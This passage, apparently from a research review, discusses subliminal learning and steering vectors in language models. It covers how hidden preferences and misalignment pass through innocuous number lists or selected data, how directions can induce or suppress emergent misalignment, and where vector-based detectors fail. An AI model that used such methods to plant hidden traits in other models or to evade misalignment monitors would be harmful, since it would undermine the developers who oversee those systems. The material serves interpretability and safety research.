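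The toy student develops a general preference for owls only if the shift it learns while writing numbers also applies when someone asks about animals. This would happen if the student added the same vector to its hidden states in both situations.

In June 2026, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, reported that a single vector of this kind accounts for most of the transfer in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. They compared two difference-in-means vectors. The teacher vector is the average change in hidden states when a system prompt to love an animal replaces a neutral one. The student vector is the average change that fine-tuning causes under a neutral prompt. During training, the student vector became closely aligned with the teacher vector, but the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1 in students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

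To test whether the vectors caused the transfer, the researchers changed each end of the process:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the teacher vector while the instructed teacher writes numbers | The student acquires almost none of the preference |
| Add the teacher vector to a model without the instruction, then train a student on its numbers | The student acquires the preference |
| Reset the trained student's hidden states along the student vector to their original values | More than half of the preference disappears |
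| Add the student vector to the original model | The model shows the preference without fine-tuning |

This account also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, students tended to acquire stronger preferences for the animals that the teacher vector could make a model prefer through direct steering (ρ = 0.75). Neither steering nor training on the numbers had an effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. The account also fits the need for a shared base model, because different models represent the same concept with different vectors. Steering OLMo-3 with its own vectors for various traits made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote under the same traits.

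Blank and colleagues report that adding the student vector in Qwen did not fully reproduce the preference for cats. Their results were also less clear when they trained for ten passes through the data instead of two.

Hadley and Gultepe's results conflict with this account more directly. In Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they compared teachers biased by a steering vector with teachers biased by a system prompt. Students of the steered teachers learned to imitate the vector, even at the layer where it had been added. Students of the prompted teachers did not, although their preferences changed about as much or more. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector, since Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats" rather than from the instruction to love cats. But they also trained a steering vector on the prompted teachers' numbers, and it did not reliably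 transfer the preference. The single-vector account is well supported for Qwen2.5-7B but may not hold for every model.

Hadley and Gultepe also found that adding random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student strengthened transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. This suggests that accidental connections in the weights carry the signal, since noise should have weakened transfer if the numbers reflected meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives. Overlapping unembedding vectors are one source of accidental connections, but earlier layers can create others.

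### How weak correlations add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, give a more general explanation that does not depend on what happens in particular layers. They start from the hypothesis that a model's log-probabilities for whole responses have a simple structure:

log P(r | s, p) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here s is the system prompt, p is the user's prompt, r is the response, and φ and ψ turn them into vectors with roughly 10,000 dimensions. The formula resembles the one for a logit, but it covers entire responses. The effect of a system prompt such as "You really love owls", compared with an empty one (∅), is then:

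log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p) ≈ (φ(s) − φ(∅)) · ψ(p, r)

A training example has a positive value if the system prompt makes it more likely. Most examples unrelated to owls have a small positive or negative value. Fine-tuning moves φ(∅) in a direction that depends on the sum of the examples' vectors. If enough of these vectors point slightly towards φ(s), the model starts to behave as if it had received the system prompt.

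Suppose the values follow a bell curve with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1. Only about 52% of the examples would point towards owls, so reading them one at a time would reveal almost nothing. Over 10,000 independent examples, their sum would be about 500, with a standard deviation of only 100.

The expected value of the left-hand side, over replies the teacher writes under the system prompt, is positive whenever the prompt changes the replies at all. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* that this expected value is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative.

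The same argument applies to traits other than a preference for owls. Harmless training data should be able to make a model misaligned if the examples are slightly more likely under a system prompt that describes a malicious character. Ordinary data should also work if someone selects the right examples. Aden-Ali and colleagues scored pairs of preferred and rejected answers from a generic dataset by how much a system prompt strengthened the preference, and kept the highest-scoring pairs. Training on these subsets made models respond in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish, or adopt the persona of an evil ruler.

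Liu and colleagues tested the adding-up step in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For single examples, the score correlated only weakly with the immediate effect of training on that example (0.05 to 0.27). They then sorted the examples into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group. The group's average score correlated strongly with how far the student had moved after 200 steps (0.77 to 0.85). Averaging within groups removes noise and would raise the correlation anyway, but the account also says that the effect arises by adding up across examples.

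The amount of misalignment was harder to predict. Qwen students trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time, compared with only 0.6% for Llama students, although both had moved in the expected direction. Penalising this movement during training cut Qwen's rate to 6.4%.

The theory also doesn't fully account for how effects transfer between models. According to Syla and Li's (2026) notes on a lecture by one of Aden-Ali's co-authors, ψ should be roughly the same in different models, so a dataset selected with one model should affect another. The preference data did transfer in this way. But in a separate experiment by Liu and colleagues, Qwen students trained on numbers from a misaligned Qwen teacher gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, while Llama and Gemma students did so less than 1% of the time. Number lists seem to carry mostly model-specific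 signals.

### What someone can learn from output probabilities

Someone who has the unembedding matrix and all the output probabilities can usually work out the final hidden state. In the toy model, the odds of "honest" against "fraud" give the first coordinate, and the odds of "owl" against 087 then give the second. For a real model, the calculation needs as many independent odds as the hidden state has dimensions. It does not recover the hidden states of the middle layers, where abstract concepts are usually easier to find.

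A few probabilities give much less information about which concept was added. Adding (2.5, 0) to the toy hidden state makes it more "honest" and raises the logit of 087 by 0.5. Adding the owl direction raises that logit by the same amount, so a rise in one unrelated token is not enough to identify the concept that caused it.

An investigator who has the model can identify a concept from many of its outputs. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the system prompt that made 10,000 of a teacher model's number lists most likely. In 18 of 20 attempts, the prompt they recovered named the animal the teacher preferred. The method sometimes worked even on lists that did not transfer the preference to a student model. It requires running the model with many candidate prompts and computing gradients through it, which someone who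 sees only the probabilities cannot do.

It is harder to identify a trait from a student's answers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 students a hidden preference for an animal or colour and ranked 30 possible answers by how much their log-probability had risen. When the rise was measured against the original model, the right answer came first for only five students, because related words often rose more, such as "hawk" in students given a preference for eagles. Comparing the students with each other raised this to 17. A method based on the changes in the weights got 25 right.

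A trait can be detectable in a model's token probabilities but not in its sampled text. In one full fine-tuning run, the probability of "cat" rose steadily for about a thousand steps, but the model almost never named cats because the sampling procedure discarded unlikely tokens. A trait can also be present inside the model without being detectable in the probabilities. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* describes a clear internal representation of a bias in Phi-3-medium that did not affect which answers the model chose.

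Even when a concept shows in a model's output, the model's attitude to it may be unclear. Amjith and colleagues trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model instructed to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named cats 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. If misalignment behaves similarly, training on the outputs of a model that condemned deception could also raise the probability of words about deception.

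## Building a steering vector and applying it

In the experiments on subliminal learning, researchers made a model favour an animal by adding a single vector to its hidden states. Researchers can try the same with any concept for which they have a vector. Whether it works depends on how they obtained the vector and on the layers and token positions where they add it.

### Adding, ablating and swapping

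Steering replaces the hidden state h at a chosen layer with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. Hidden states are longer in some layers and models than in others, so the same α can have almost no effect in one and overwhelm another. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, get around this by giving v a length of 1 and multiplying it by the average length of the hidden states at that layer. With α = 0.5, the added vector is then half as long as a typical hidden state.

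Ablation removes the part of h that lies along v:

h − (h · v̂)v̂

Here v̂ is v rescaled to length 1. Steering with a negative α moves every hidden state by the same amount, even where the concept was absent, and can push the state towards the opposite concept. Ablation removes only the component along v̂ that the hidden state already has.

A swap exchanges one concept for another. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues first find the two coefficients for which c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ comes closest to h. They then exchange the coefficients, which gives

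h + (c₁ − c₂)(v₂ − v₁)

Everything in h at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates, the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), and the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The hidden state (3.6, 0.8, 5) contains three times the "spider" vector plus the "ant" vector. The reading for each word is the dot product of its vector with the hidden state.

| Operation | Hidden state | Reading for "spider" | Reading for "ant" |
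|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3.6, 0.8, 5) | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Add "ant" with α = 2 | (4.8, 2.4, 5) | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Ablate "spider" | (0, 0.8, 5) | 0 | 0.64 |
| Swap "spider" and "ant" | (2.8, 2.4, 5) | 2.8 | 3.6 |

Because the two vectors overlap, adding "ant" also raises the reading for "spider", and ablating "spider" removes most of the reading for "ant". The swap accounts for this overlap.

The strength can also vary with the hidden state. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve a small Qwen model's mathematics, Astra found that the model often got stuck repeating itself, and edited some of the small model's weights to prevent this. ZhiW and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (2026) that the edit is a form of steering. Like ablation, it pushes activations along a fixed direction by an amount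 that depends linearly on the activations. Because the dependence is linear, Astra could build the edit into the model's weights instead of running extra code. The group improved the results further by training a second vector to set the size of the push.

### Five sources of vectors

| Source | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Texts with and without the concept | Includes anything else that differs between the two sets |
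| Gradient descent | Prompts with examples of the desired output | The vector can have unrelated effects in other conditions |
| J-lens | A fitted lens and a word for the concept | Many behaviours have no suitable word |
| New token | Prompts with examples of the desired output | Works only through the prompt |
| Single neuron | The model's weights and a way to choose the neuron | No neuron may match the concept |

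Sparse autoencoder features are a sixth option, but they require training an autoencoder first. Scherbakov and colleagues avoided them because of growing evidence that these autoencoders miss features the model uses and do worse than simpler methods in practice.

### Averages over contrasting stories

The two sets of texts used for a difference in means should differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. Collecting such texts by hand is slow, which has limited most studies to a few concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues had two language models write the texts for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts related to AI safety. Humans supplied only a short description of each pair. The description for genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking, for example, contrasted an agent that works towards the intended goal with one that exploits the reward system for credit.

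The writing model invented a setting and wrote two stories in it, one for each side of the pair. Each side had 1,000 stories, covering five languages and ten genres. The two million stories cost about $500 in total. The researchers ran them through six models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and calculated the difference in means for each pair, leaving out the first 50 tokens of every story. The direction depends as much on the chosen opposite as on the concept, so honesty minus deception would give a different direction from honesty minus tactlessness.

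Vectors built from eight stories per side classified new stories fairly well, with median AUCs between 0.81 and 0.93. But two vectors built from separate sets of that size had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the similarity was at least 0.91, and with 500 it exceeded 0.99. So if a researcher stops collecting texts once the vector classifies well, another sample may not reproduce its direction.

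The vectors also worked outside the invented stories. Scherbakov and colleagues ranked real chats and web pages by how strongly they aligned with each vector, and had another model check the top results. These included at least one genuine example for every vector in each of the three model families, and at least 64 for about nine in ten vectors. This is an easy test because it ignores the examples a vector missed and the false alarms further down the ranking. Specialised coding problems and adversarial safety behaviours had the fewest examples, while broad differences of style had the most.

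To test steering, the researchers wrote neutral prompts on each pair's theme and added the vector at every token of the reply. A judge model gave each reply 0 to 2 points each for expressing the concept, relevance to the prompt and fluency. The researchers then took the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is low if any of them is low. At the best layer and strength for each model, the average was 1.18 for Gemma, 1.24 for Qwen and 1.27 for Llama. For comparison, a reply with 1 point for the concept and 1.5 for each of the others would get about 1.29. Using one layer and strength per model for more than a thousand pairs gives moderate control of most of them, and tuning each pair separately would probably do better.

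Synthetic texts may even work better than real ones. Astra built its direction from short synthetic passages with and without repetition, and ZhiW and colleagues found that this direction worked substantially better than one built from the Qwen model's own outputs. A likely reason is that the short pairs differ in little besides the repetition.

### Vectors trained on desired outputs

Instead of averaging hidden states, researchers can search for the vector that makes examples of the desired output most likely. They start from an arbitrary v, add it to the hidden states while the model reads an example, and use gradient descent to reduce

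loss = −log P(desired output | prompt, with v added) + penalty

The model's weights don't change. The penalty discourages unwanted changes to the model's other predictions. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) cites several comparisons in which such vectors steer better than differences in means and damage text quality less.

However, gradient descent only optimises a vector to produce a target behaviour, and a vector can do that without representing a concept. Hewitt trained one vector that produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths, one of them negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produced one behaviour but produced an unrelated third when added together. If directions always represented concepts, increasing a vector's strength would strengthen the same concept, and adding two vectors would combine their concepts.

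One could object that Hewitt searched for these vectors on purpose, and that ordinary ones may behave better. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined what makes a vector natural, and that averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too. The experiments don't show how often ordinary steering vectors have such effects, but they show that a vector's success at one strength doesn't guarantee how it will behave at another strength or in combination.

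### Vectors made from a word

The J-lens gives a vector for every token in the vocabulary, so researchers need only a word for a concept to steer towards it. Fitting the lens takes computing power, but they do it once per model rather than once per concept.

Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, tried this on Qwen3-1.7B. For comparison, Makwana used an existing vector for writing in capital letters, which others had obtained by a more resource-intensive method, from a copy of the model fine-tuned to write that way. Vectors made from a few related words worked very well for simple styles, such as writing in capitals or speaking in an odd manner. For complex behaviours that a few words cannot clearly describe, they were brittle and tended to cause hallucinations. Misalignment is closer to these complex behaviours than to the simple styles. This was one informal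 test on a very small model, but the results are what one would expect from a lens that represents single tokens.

A better lens might improve steering a little. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that hidden states at some positions add a lot of noise to the J-lens average. Their J++ lens sorts the hidden states into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and learns weights that mostly discard the noisy clusters. J++ still produces one matrix per layer, so it yields steering vectors in the same way. The preliminary tests they describe measured how well the lens reveals intermediate concepts and did not cover steering.

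### The part of a vector that controls what a model reports

Researchers can also use J-lens vectors to test which part of an ordinary concept vector produces its effect. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. When the model was about to answer "Soccer", they swapped the J-lens vectors for soccer and rugby at every token position, and the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new item from outside the top ten answers into the top five in 88% of trials.

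This result is not very surprising, since J-lens vectors are by definition the directions that tend to make a model say a word. The researchers therefore built concept vectors another way. For rugby, for example, they took the hidden state after "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into two parts, the nearest sum of 16 J-lens vectors and the remainder, and repeated the swap with each part.

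| Vectors used in the swap | Typical share of the concept vector's variance | Trials with the new item in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | – | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

The researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size, which made the J-space part about four times its natural length relative to the whole vector. The table therefore compares how effective the directions are, not how much each part contributes in an unmodified model. Even so, the remainder hardly affected the answer. Its effect fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-lens readings at their original values, so its small effect came from later layers turning it back into J-space content.

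In a related test, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" while the model read this message. In most trials the model named the word when asked what it detected, and the vector did not make it write "lightning" elsewhere in the reply. This does not clearly show that the model is observing its own state. Shiller (2026) reran such tests on a wide range of models in *LLM Introspection* and concluded that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, although outsiders cannot examine the strongest candidates for introspection in this way.

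The J-space part also matters for some silent reasoning. When Claude had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the intermediate concept "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps succeeded on 70% of 50 similar prompts in Sonnet 4.5 and on 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. A swap depends on the original concept being present. In a test with several kinds of concept, swaps worked best for countries, which the J-lens detected strongly beforehand, and poorly for number words, which it detected weakly.

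Steering did not change other behaviour at all. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language it was reading, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the J-lens just as often during these last two tasks, but the model was not using it to perform them.

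A swap that changes what a model says about itself may therefore not change how it behaves. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, found a similar separation without the J-lens. They steered four open models with vectors from nine extraction methods, applying each vector at the same strength both while a model answered a questionnaire about its appetite for risk and while it did a risk-taking task. The directions that changed the answers were largely separate from those that changed the behaviour. If the same is true of misalignment, a steered model's description of itself as honest would be poor evidence that the vector had made it honest.

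### Teaching the model a new word

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) introduced neologism learning, which creates a new word for a concept that lacks a suitable one. The method adds a token to the vocabulary and trains only that token's input embedding. All other weights stay frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before on text that doesn't contain the new word.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on Gemma-3-4B in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They initialized the new token's embedding to that of a neutral word such as "accurate", then added a request like "Give me a ~word answer" to 700 questions, where "~word" is the new token. For each question, they had replies with the desired quality and the model's usual replies. They used gradient descent to adjust the embedding so that replies with the desired quality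 became more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to the usual replies.

They measured how much the new word closed the gap between the model's usual replies and the training examples on 100 other questions. It closed 103% of the gap for flattery and for wrong answers, 98% for single-sentence replies and 95% for refusals, but only 36% for long replies. Putting ten examples in the prompt instead of using the new word worked far less well for this model.

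The embedding goes through the whole network from the first layer, unlike a vector added at a middle layer, and the model can use it as it would any other word in the prompt. It can combine two new words in one request, respond to the negation of one, and answer questions about them. For the single-sentence word, Gemma offered the seemingly wrong synonym "lack", yet asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a separate Google model, from 37 to 4. Such descriptions are not always accurate, so the researchers checked each one by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word. Longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, and the best single synonym closed 39%.

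A later experiment used the method to find out what an "evil" steering vector contained. The experimenter built the vector from Qwen2.5-7B's replies to the same questions with and without instructions to be evil, using a difference in means. The vector seemed to work, since a judge model rated the steered replies 93 out of 100 for evil on average. The experimenter then trained a new word on those replies and asked the model to explain it. The model described something close to existential dread, with only a hint of evil.

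To check this, the experimenter told the model to be dreadful but not evil. The hidden states for these replies lay about as far along the "evil" vector as those for the steered replies, but the judge gave the new replies an evil score of only 19. A detector based on the vector would have flagged gloomy but harmless text. A vector for sycophancy responded to warmth in much the same way.

The evidence that the vector represents dread more than evil is weaker. An instruction to be evil but not dreadful also moved replies along the vector, only slightly less far. A word trained on the original replies, rather than the steered ones, seemed to mean ordinary evil. One plausible explanation is that a model told to be evil writes like a melodrama villain, so the average includes both brooding style and malice.

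### The output vectors of single neurons

A model's weights already contain many vectors that work like steering vectors. Each feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in certain contexts. Researchers had mostly given up on interpreting single neurons because many respond to several unrelated things.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, looks instead at what neurons add to the stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In the cases sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when the researchers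 moved it to most other layers.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reached a similar conclusion about a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Most of its neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the others, though some had several important roles. Removing the weakest 92% of the activations in each run raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that a neuron has most of its influence when it responds strongly.

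Choosing a neuron still takes work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. The selection was based on the passages that activated each neuron most, automatic descriptions, and J-lens readings of its output vector. Neither the neurons nor the vectors needed training or labelled examples. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they did about as well as trained methods. This makes them a good first thing to try for a concept that has no labelled data.

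Pushing a neuron picked at random usually does little of interest. The *Neuron Persona Library* documents an experiment in which researchers pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?". The pushes were large, starting at 1.25 times the typical length of a hidden state, and were reduced only if the reply was incoherent. In about 4% of replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. When the researchers reran 580 clear cases with the prompts grouped differently, 44 did not reproduce.

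### Choosing layers and token positions

Where a researcher reads the hidden states can determine whether the same texts produce a steering vector that works. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) showed this in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* with 512 concepts, including moods, experts, fears and people who love a particular place. For each concept, they used 400 short statements and put an instruction before half of them, such as "play someone afraid of marriage". They then learned a vector that separated the hidden states of the statements with the instruction from those without it.

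Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. The earlier study that introduced these 512 concepts always read the hidden state at the closing marker. In Llama-3.1-8B, this made 99% of moods steerable but only about 10% of fears. When the hidden state was read at the opening marker instead, 74.5% of fears and 72.5% of moods were steerable.

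How much information from the instruction reaches each of these tokens through attention varies with the layer and the concept. Testing every combination of four tokens over 32 layers would take 4³² trials, so Davarmanesh and colleagues chose, at each layer, the token that paid most attention to the instruction:

chosen token = the one with the highest total attention to the instruction, in any prompt

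This raised the share of concepts they could steer from 49.3% to 78.2%.

They then changed the labels. The usual method gives the label 1 to every prompt that contains the instruction and 0 to every other prompt. But an instruction to be afraid of snakes affects an answer about one's greatest fear much more than an answer about the colour of the sky. When they replaced the 1s with the token's attention to the instruction, the share of concepts they could steer rose above 90%. With the full method, it reached about 95%, so well over 200 concepts that had seemed impossible to steer were steerable. A failed attempt to steer misalignment is therefore weak evidence that the model has no direction for it.

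Researchers can add a vector at different positions from the one where they read it. Davarmanesh and colleagues read one token per layer but added the result at every position, while Scherbakov and colleagues added theirs only as the model wrote its reply. Gurnee and colleagues' test with "lightning" depended on adding the vector to the user's message and not to the reply.

The best layers to steer differ between models. Davarmanesh and colleagues scored each layer by how often its chosen token attended to the instruction significantly more than chance would predict. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were highest from about the 5th to the 20th of 32 layers, in line with the common advice to steer in the middle. The highest scores were concentrated in the early layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, with a second group near the end for some concepts, and in the later layers of the larger Qwen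 models. On a sample of 25 concepts, steering the highest-scoring layers worked much better than steering the lowest-scoring ones. Steering more layers usually helped too. The small Llama did best with all 32 layers steered and the large one with about 70 of its 80, though half that number worked nearly as well.

The right layer can also depend on how the model is using the concept. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude needed a concept's J-lens vectors in earlier layers to avoid mentioning it and those in later layers to name it. Ablating the concept only in the earlier layers could therefore stop the model from avoiding the concept without removing its ability to name it.

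## Raising and lowering misaligned behaviour by steering

Emergent misalignment is the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow harmful task. It is a convenient test case for steering because researchers have both the misaligned model and the well-behaved model it was trained from. If a direction represents the difference between them, adding it to the well-behaved model should cause misbehaviour, and ablating it in the misaligned model should stop the misbehaviour.

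### A direction from bad medical advice

Soligo and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on Qwen2.5-14B. After they fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, 18.8% of its answers to unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck, were misaligned. They counted an answer as misaligned if GPT-4o scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, to exclude nonsense.

The researchers calculated a difference-in-means direction for each of the 48 layers from the hidden states of misaligned and aligned answers. Adding a layer's direction to the original chat model at that layer alone could produce misaligned answers for layers 12 to 31. The rate of misaligned answers reached 50% in the middle layers, well above the fine-tuned model's rate.

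The ablation tests used a lighter version of the model with only nine rank-1 adapters, which gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time. Removing each layer's own direction cut this to 0%, and removing the same direction from every layer cut it to 1%. Removing a direction taken from this medical model also cut the rate from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model fine-tuned on extreme sports recommendations with 336 larger adapters. The sports model had not trained on the medical data, so the direction must capture something the two kinds of training have in common.

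*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that misalignment in Qwen3.5-27B peaked at a moderate steering strength. At higher strengths the text became incoherent, so the lower rate of misalignment there was not a return to safe behaviour.

### Features that promote or suppress misalignment

OpenAI found that its misaligned-persona feature in GPT-4o, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, can also be used to raise or lower misalignment. Adding the feature's direction to the original model made misaligned answers more common as the strength increased. Subtracting it from misaligned models made such answers rarer, and almost completely suppressed misalignment in a model fine-tuned on insecure code, but not in one fine-tuned to give bad legal information.

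Steering was fairly crude, and some answers were incoherent or ended abruptly when it was strong enough to misalign the original model. Further training was a cleaner remedy where possible. Training on just 120 examples of secure code brought the insecure-code model back to 0% misalignment.

Fine-tuning on bad advice also makes some features less active. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), OpenAI took the 1,000 features whose activity fell most and strengthened each one in the misaligned models, using a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical hidden state. Strengthening several of them made the models behave well again. Most of the ten most effective features related to answering questions or giving advice, though one responded to sad news.

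The feature with the largest fall was also the best at restoring good behaviour. Strengthening it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model tested, while the other helpful features all made answers less coherent. On web pages, it was active on explanatory text of the kind found in consumer advice. In chats, it was most active on the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply. OpenAI therefore calls it the assistant-persona feature.

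Weakening many of the best assistant features in the original model did little to misalign it, while steering the misaligned-persona features could cause or suppress misalignment. OpenAI concludes that the persona features drive misalignment and the assistant features protect against it. Weakening the assistant features may have little effect because it moves the model away from ordinary advice without moving it towards malice in particular. Consistent with this, GPT-5 described answers steered away from the assistant persona as "creative, abstract, and whimsical".

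In other experiments, steering with a single direction could induce misalignment but only partly reverse it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports this result for models trained in two artificial settings. The paper suggests that the reversal is incomplete because fine-tuning changes the model in more ways than one direction can undo.

### Evidence for a shared direction

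Developers could monitor and suppress a single direction if every kind of misalignment used it, but they could never be sure they had found every direction if insecure code, hostility to humans and power-seeking each had its own.

The transfer from medical advice to extreme sports supports a shared direction, as does a study of where that direction comes from. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the direction in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in hidden states came from the description of the speaker rather than the content of the answers.

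Nadaf did this in four domains, including code, and kept the four main directions from each. The four sets of directions overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. When the shared directions were added to the unmodified model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. A random vector of the same length had no such effect.

Removing these directions from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training data, so the intervention may have prevented it from learning to give such advice at all. When Nadaf instead removed the directions from an already fine-tuned model as it answered, misalignment fell by only 36%.

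That is much less than Soligo and colleagues achieved by ablation in the same base model. They took their direction from a misaligned model's answers, whereas Nadaf took one from the original model and intervened at only three layers. The weaker result could mean that fine-tuning had created other routes to misalignment, or that Nadaf's intervention missed part of the original route.

Misalignment from different training data may also involve the same parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they ranked attention heads by how far each head's fine-tuned output moved the original model towards that copy's misalignment direction. The same three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies.

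They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one, and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, but in each model, replacing the top five heads reduced misaligned answers more than replacing any of the ten random sets.

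### Evidence for several directions

The evidence from vectors trained by gradient descent is less clear-cut. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky (2025) trained four vectors for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, each on a single example, a half-written web server. Each vector was trained to make the model continue the server's code with a particular piece of malicious code, such as a command that deletes every file. Dunefsky added a second vector to stop the model from refusing.

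All four vectors made answers to ordinary questions more harmful. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, the model mentioned Hitler in 17 of 100 answers with one of the vectors. It mentioned him in no answers without steering or with the anti-refusal vector alone. Yet the four vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.37 with each other, and of about 0.1 with a vector trained to make the model say "Killing all humans". These similarities are well above chance in a space with 5,120 dimensions, but too low for the vectors to share a single direction.

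Dunefsky also noticed that the kind of misalignment changed with the steering strength. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a model steered at moderate strengths talked about suppressing dissent, while at high strengths it talked about hacking and wrote code. Dunefsky very tentatively suggests that at moderate strengths the model uses whatever part of the vector fits the question, in this case the vector's general harmfulness, whereas a stronger vector overrides the question.

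In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned single layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code. Training layer 21 or 41 alone caused considerable misalignment. They then averaged the changes in that layer's hidden states and added the average to the original model. This reproduced some of the misalignment, but matching the fine-tuned model's level of misalignment made the answers less coherent than fine-tuning had. The researchers concluded that no single vector at one layer captures the whole effect. That may be right, but they measured the changes on an unrelated task, so they may also have extracted a poor vector.

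The most direct evidence against a shared direction comes from a draft study of six misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Two were trained on bad medical advice, two on risky advice about finance and sports, one on helpful answers full of profanity, and one on malicious answers. The two medical vectors were very similar (0.853), as were the finance and sports vectors (0.746). But the average medical vector was nearly perpendicular (about 100°) to the average of the profanity and malicious vectors.

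However, the profanity and malicious vectors were 57 to 64% effective at steering the models trained on bad advice, while vectors from those models were only 12 to 15% effective at steering the profanity and malicious models. So vectors that point in quite different directions can still have related effects. The draft also puts medical and financial advice in different groups, whereas other researchers have found that the directions for the two are very similar in other models.

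Misaligned models can also differ in how they misbehave. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight open models, using 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often showed very different mixes of these behaviours. Steering with a direction could therefore reduce the overall rate while leaving one kind of misbehaviour largely unchanged.

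### How the extraction method can produce either answer

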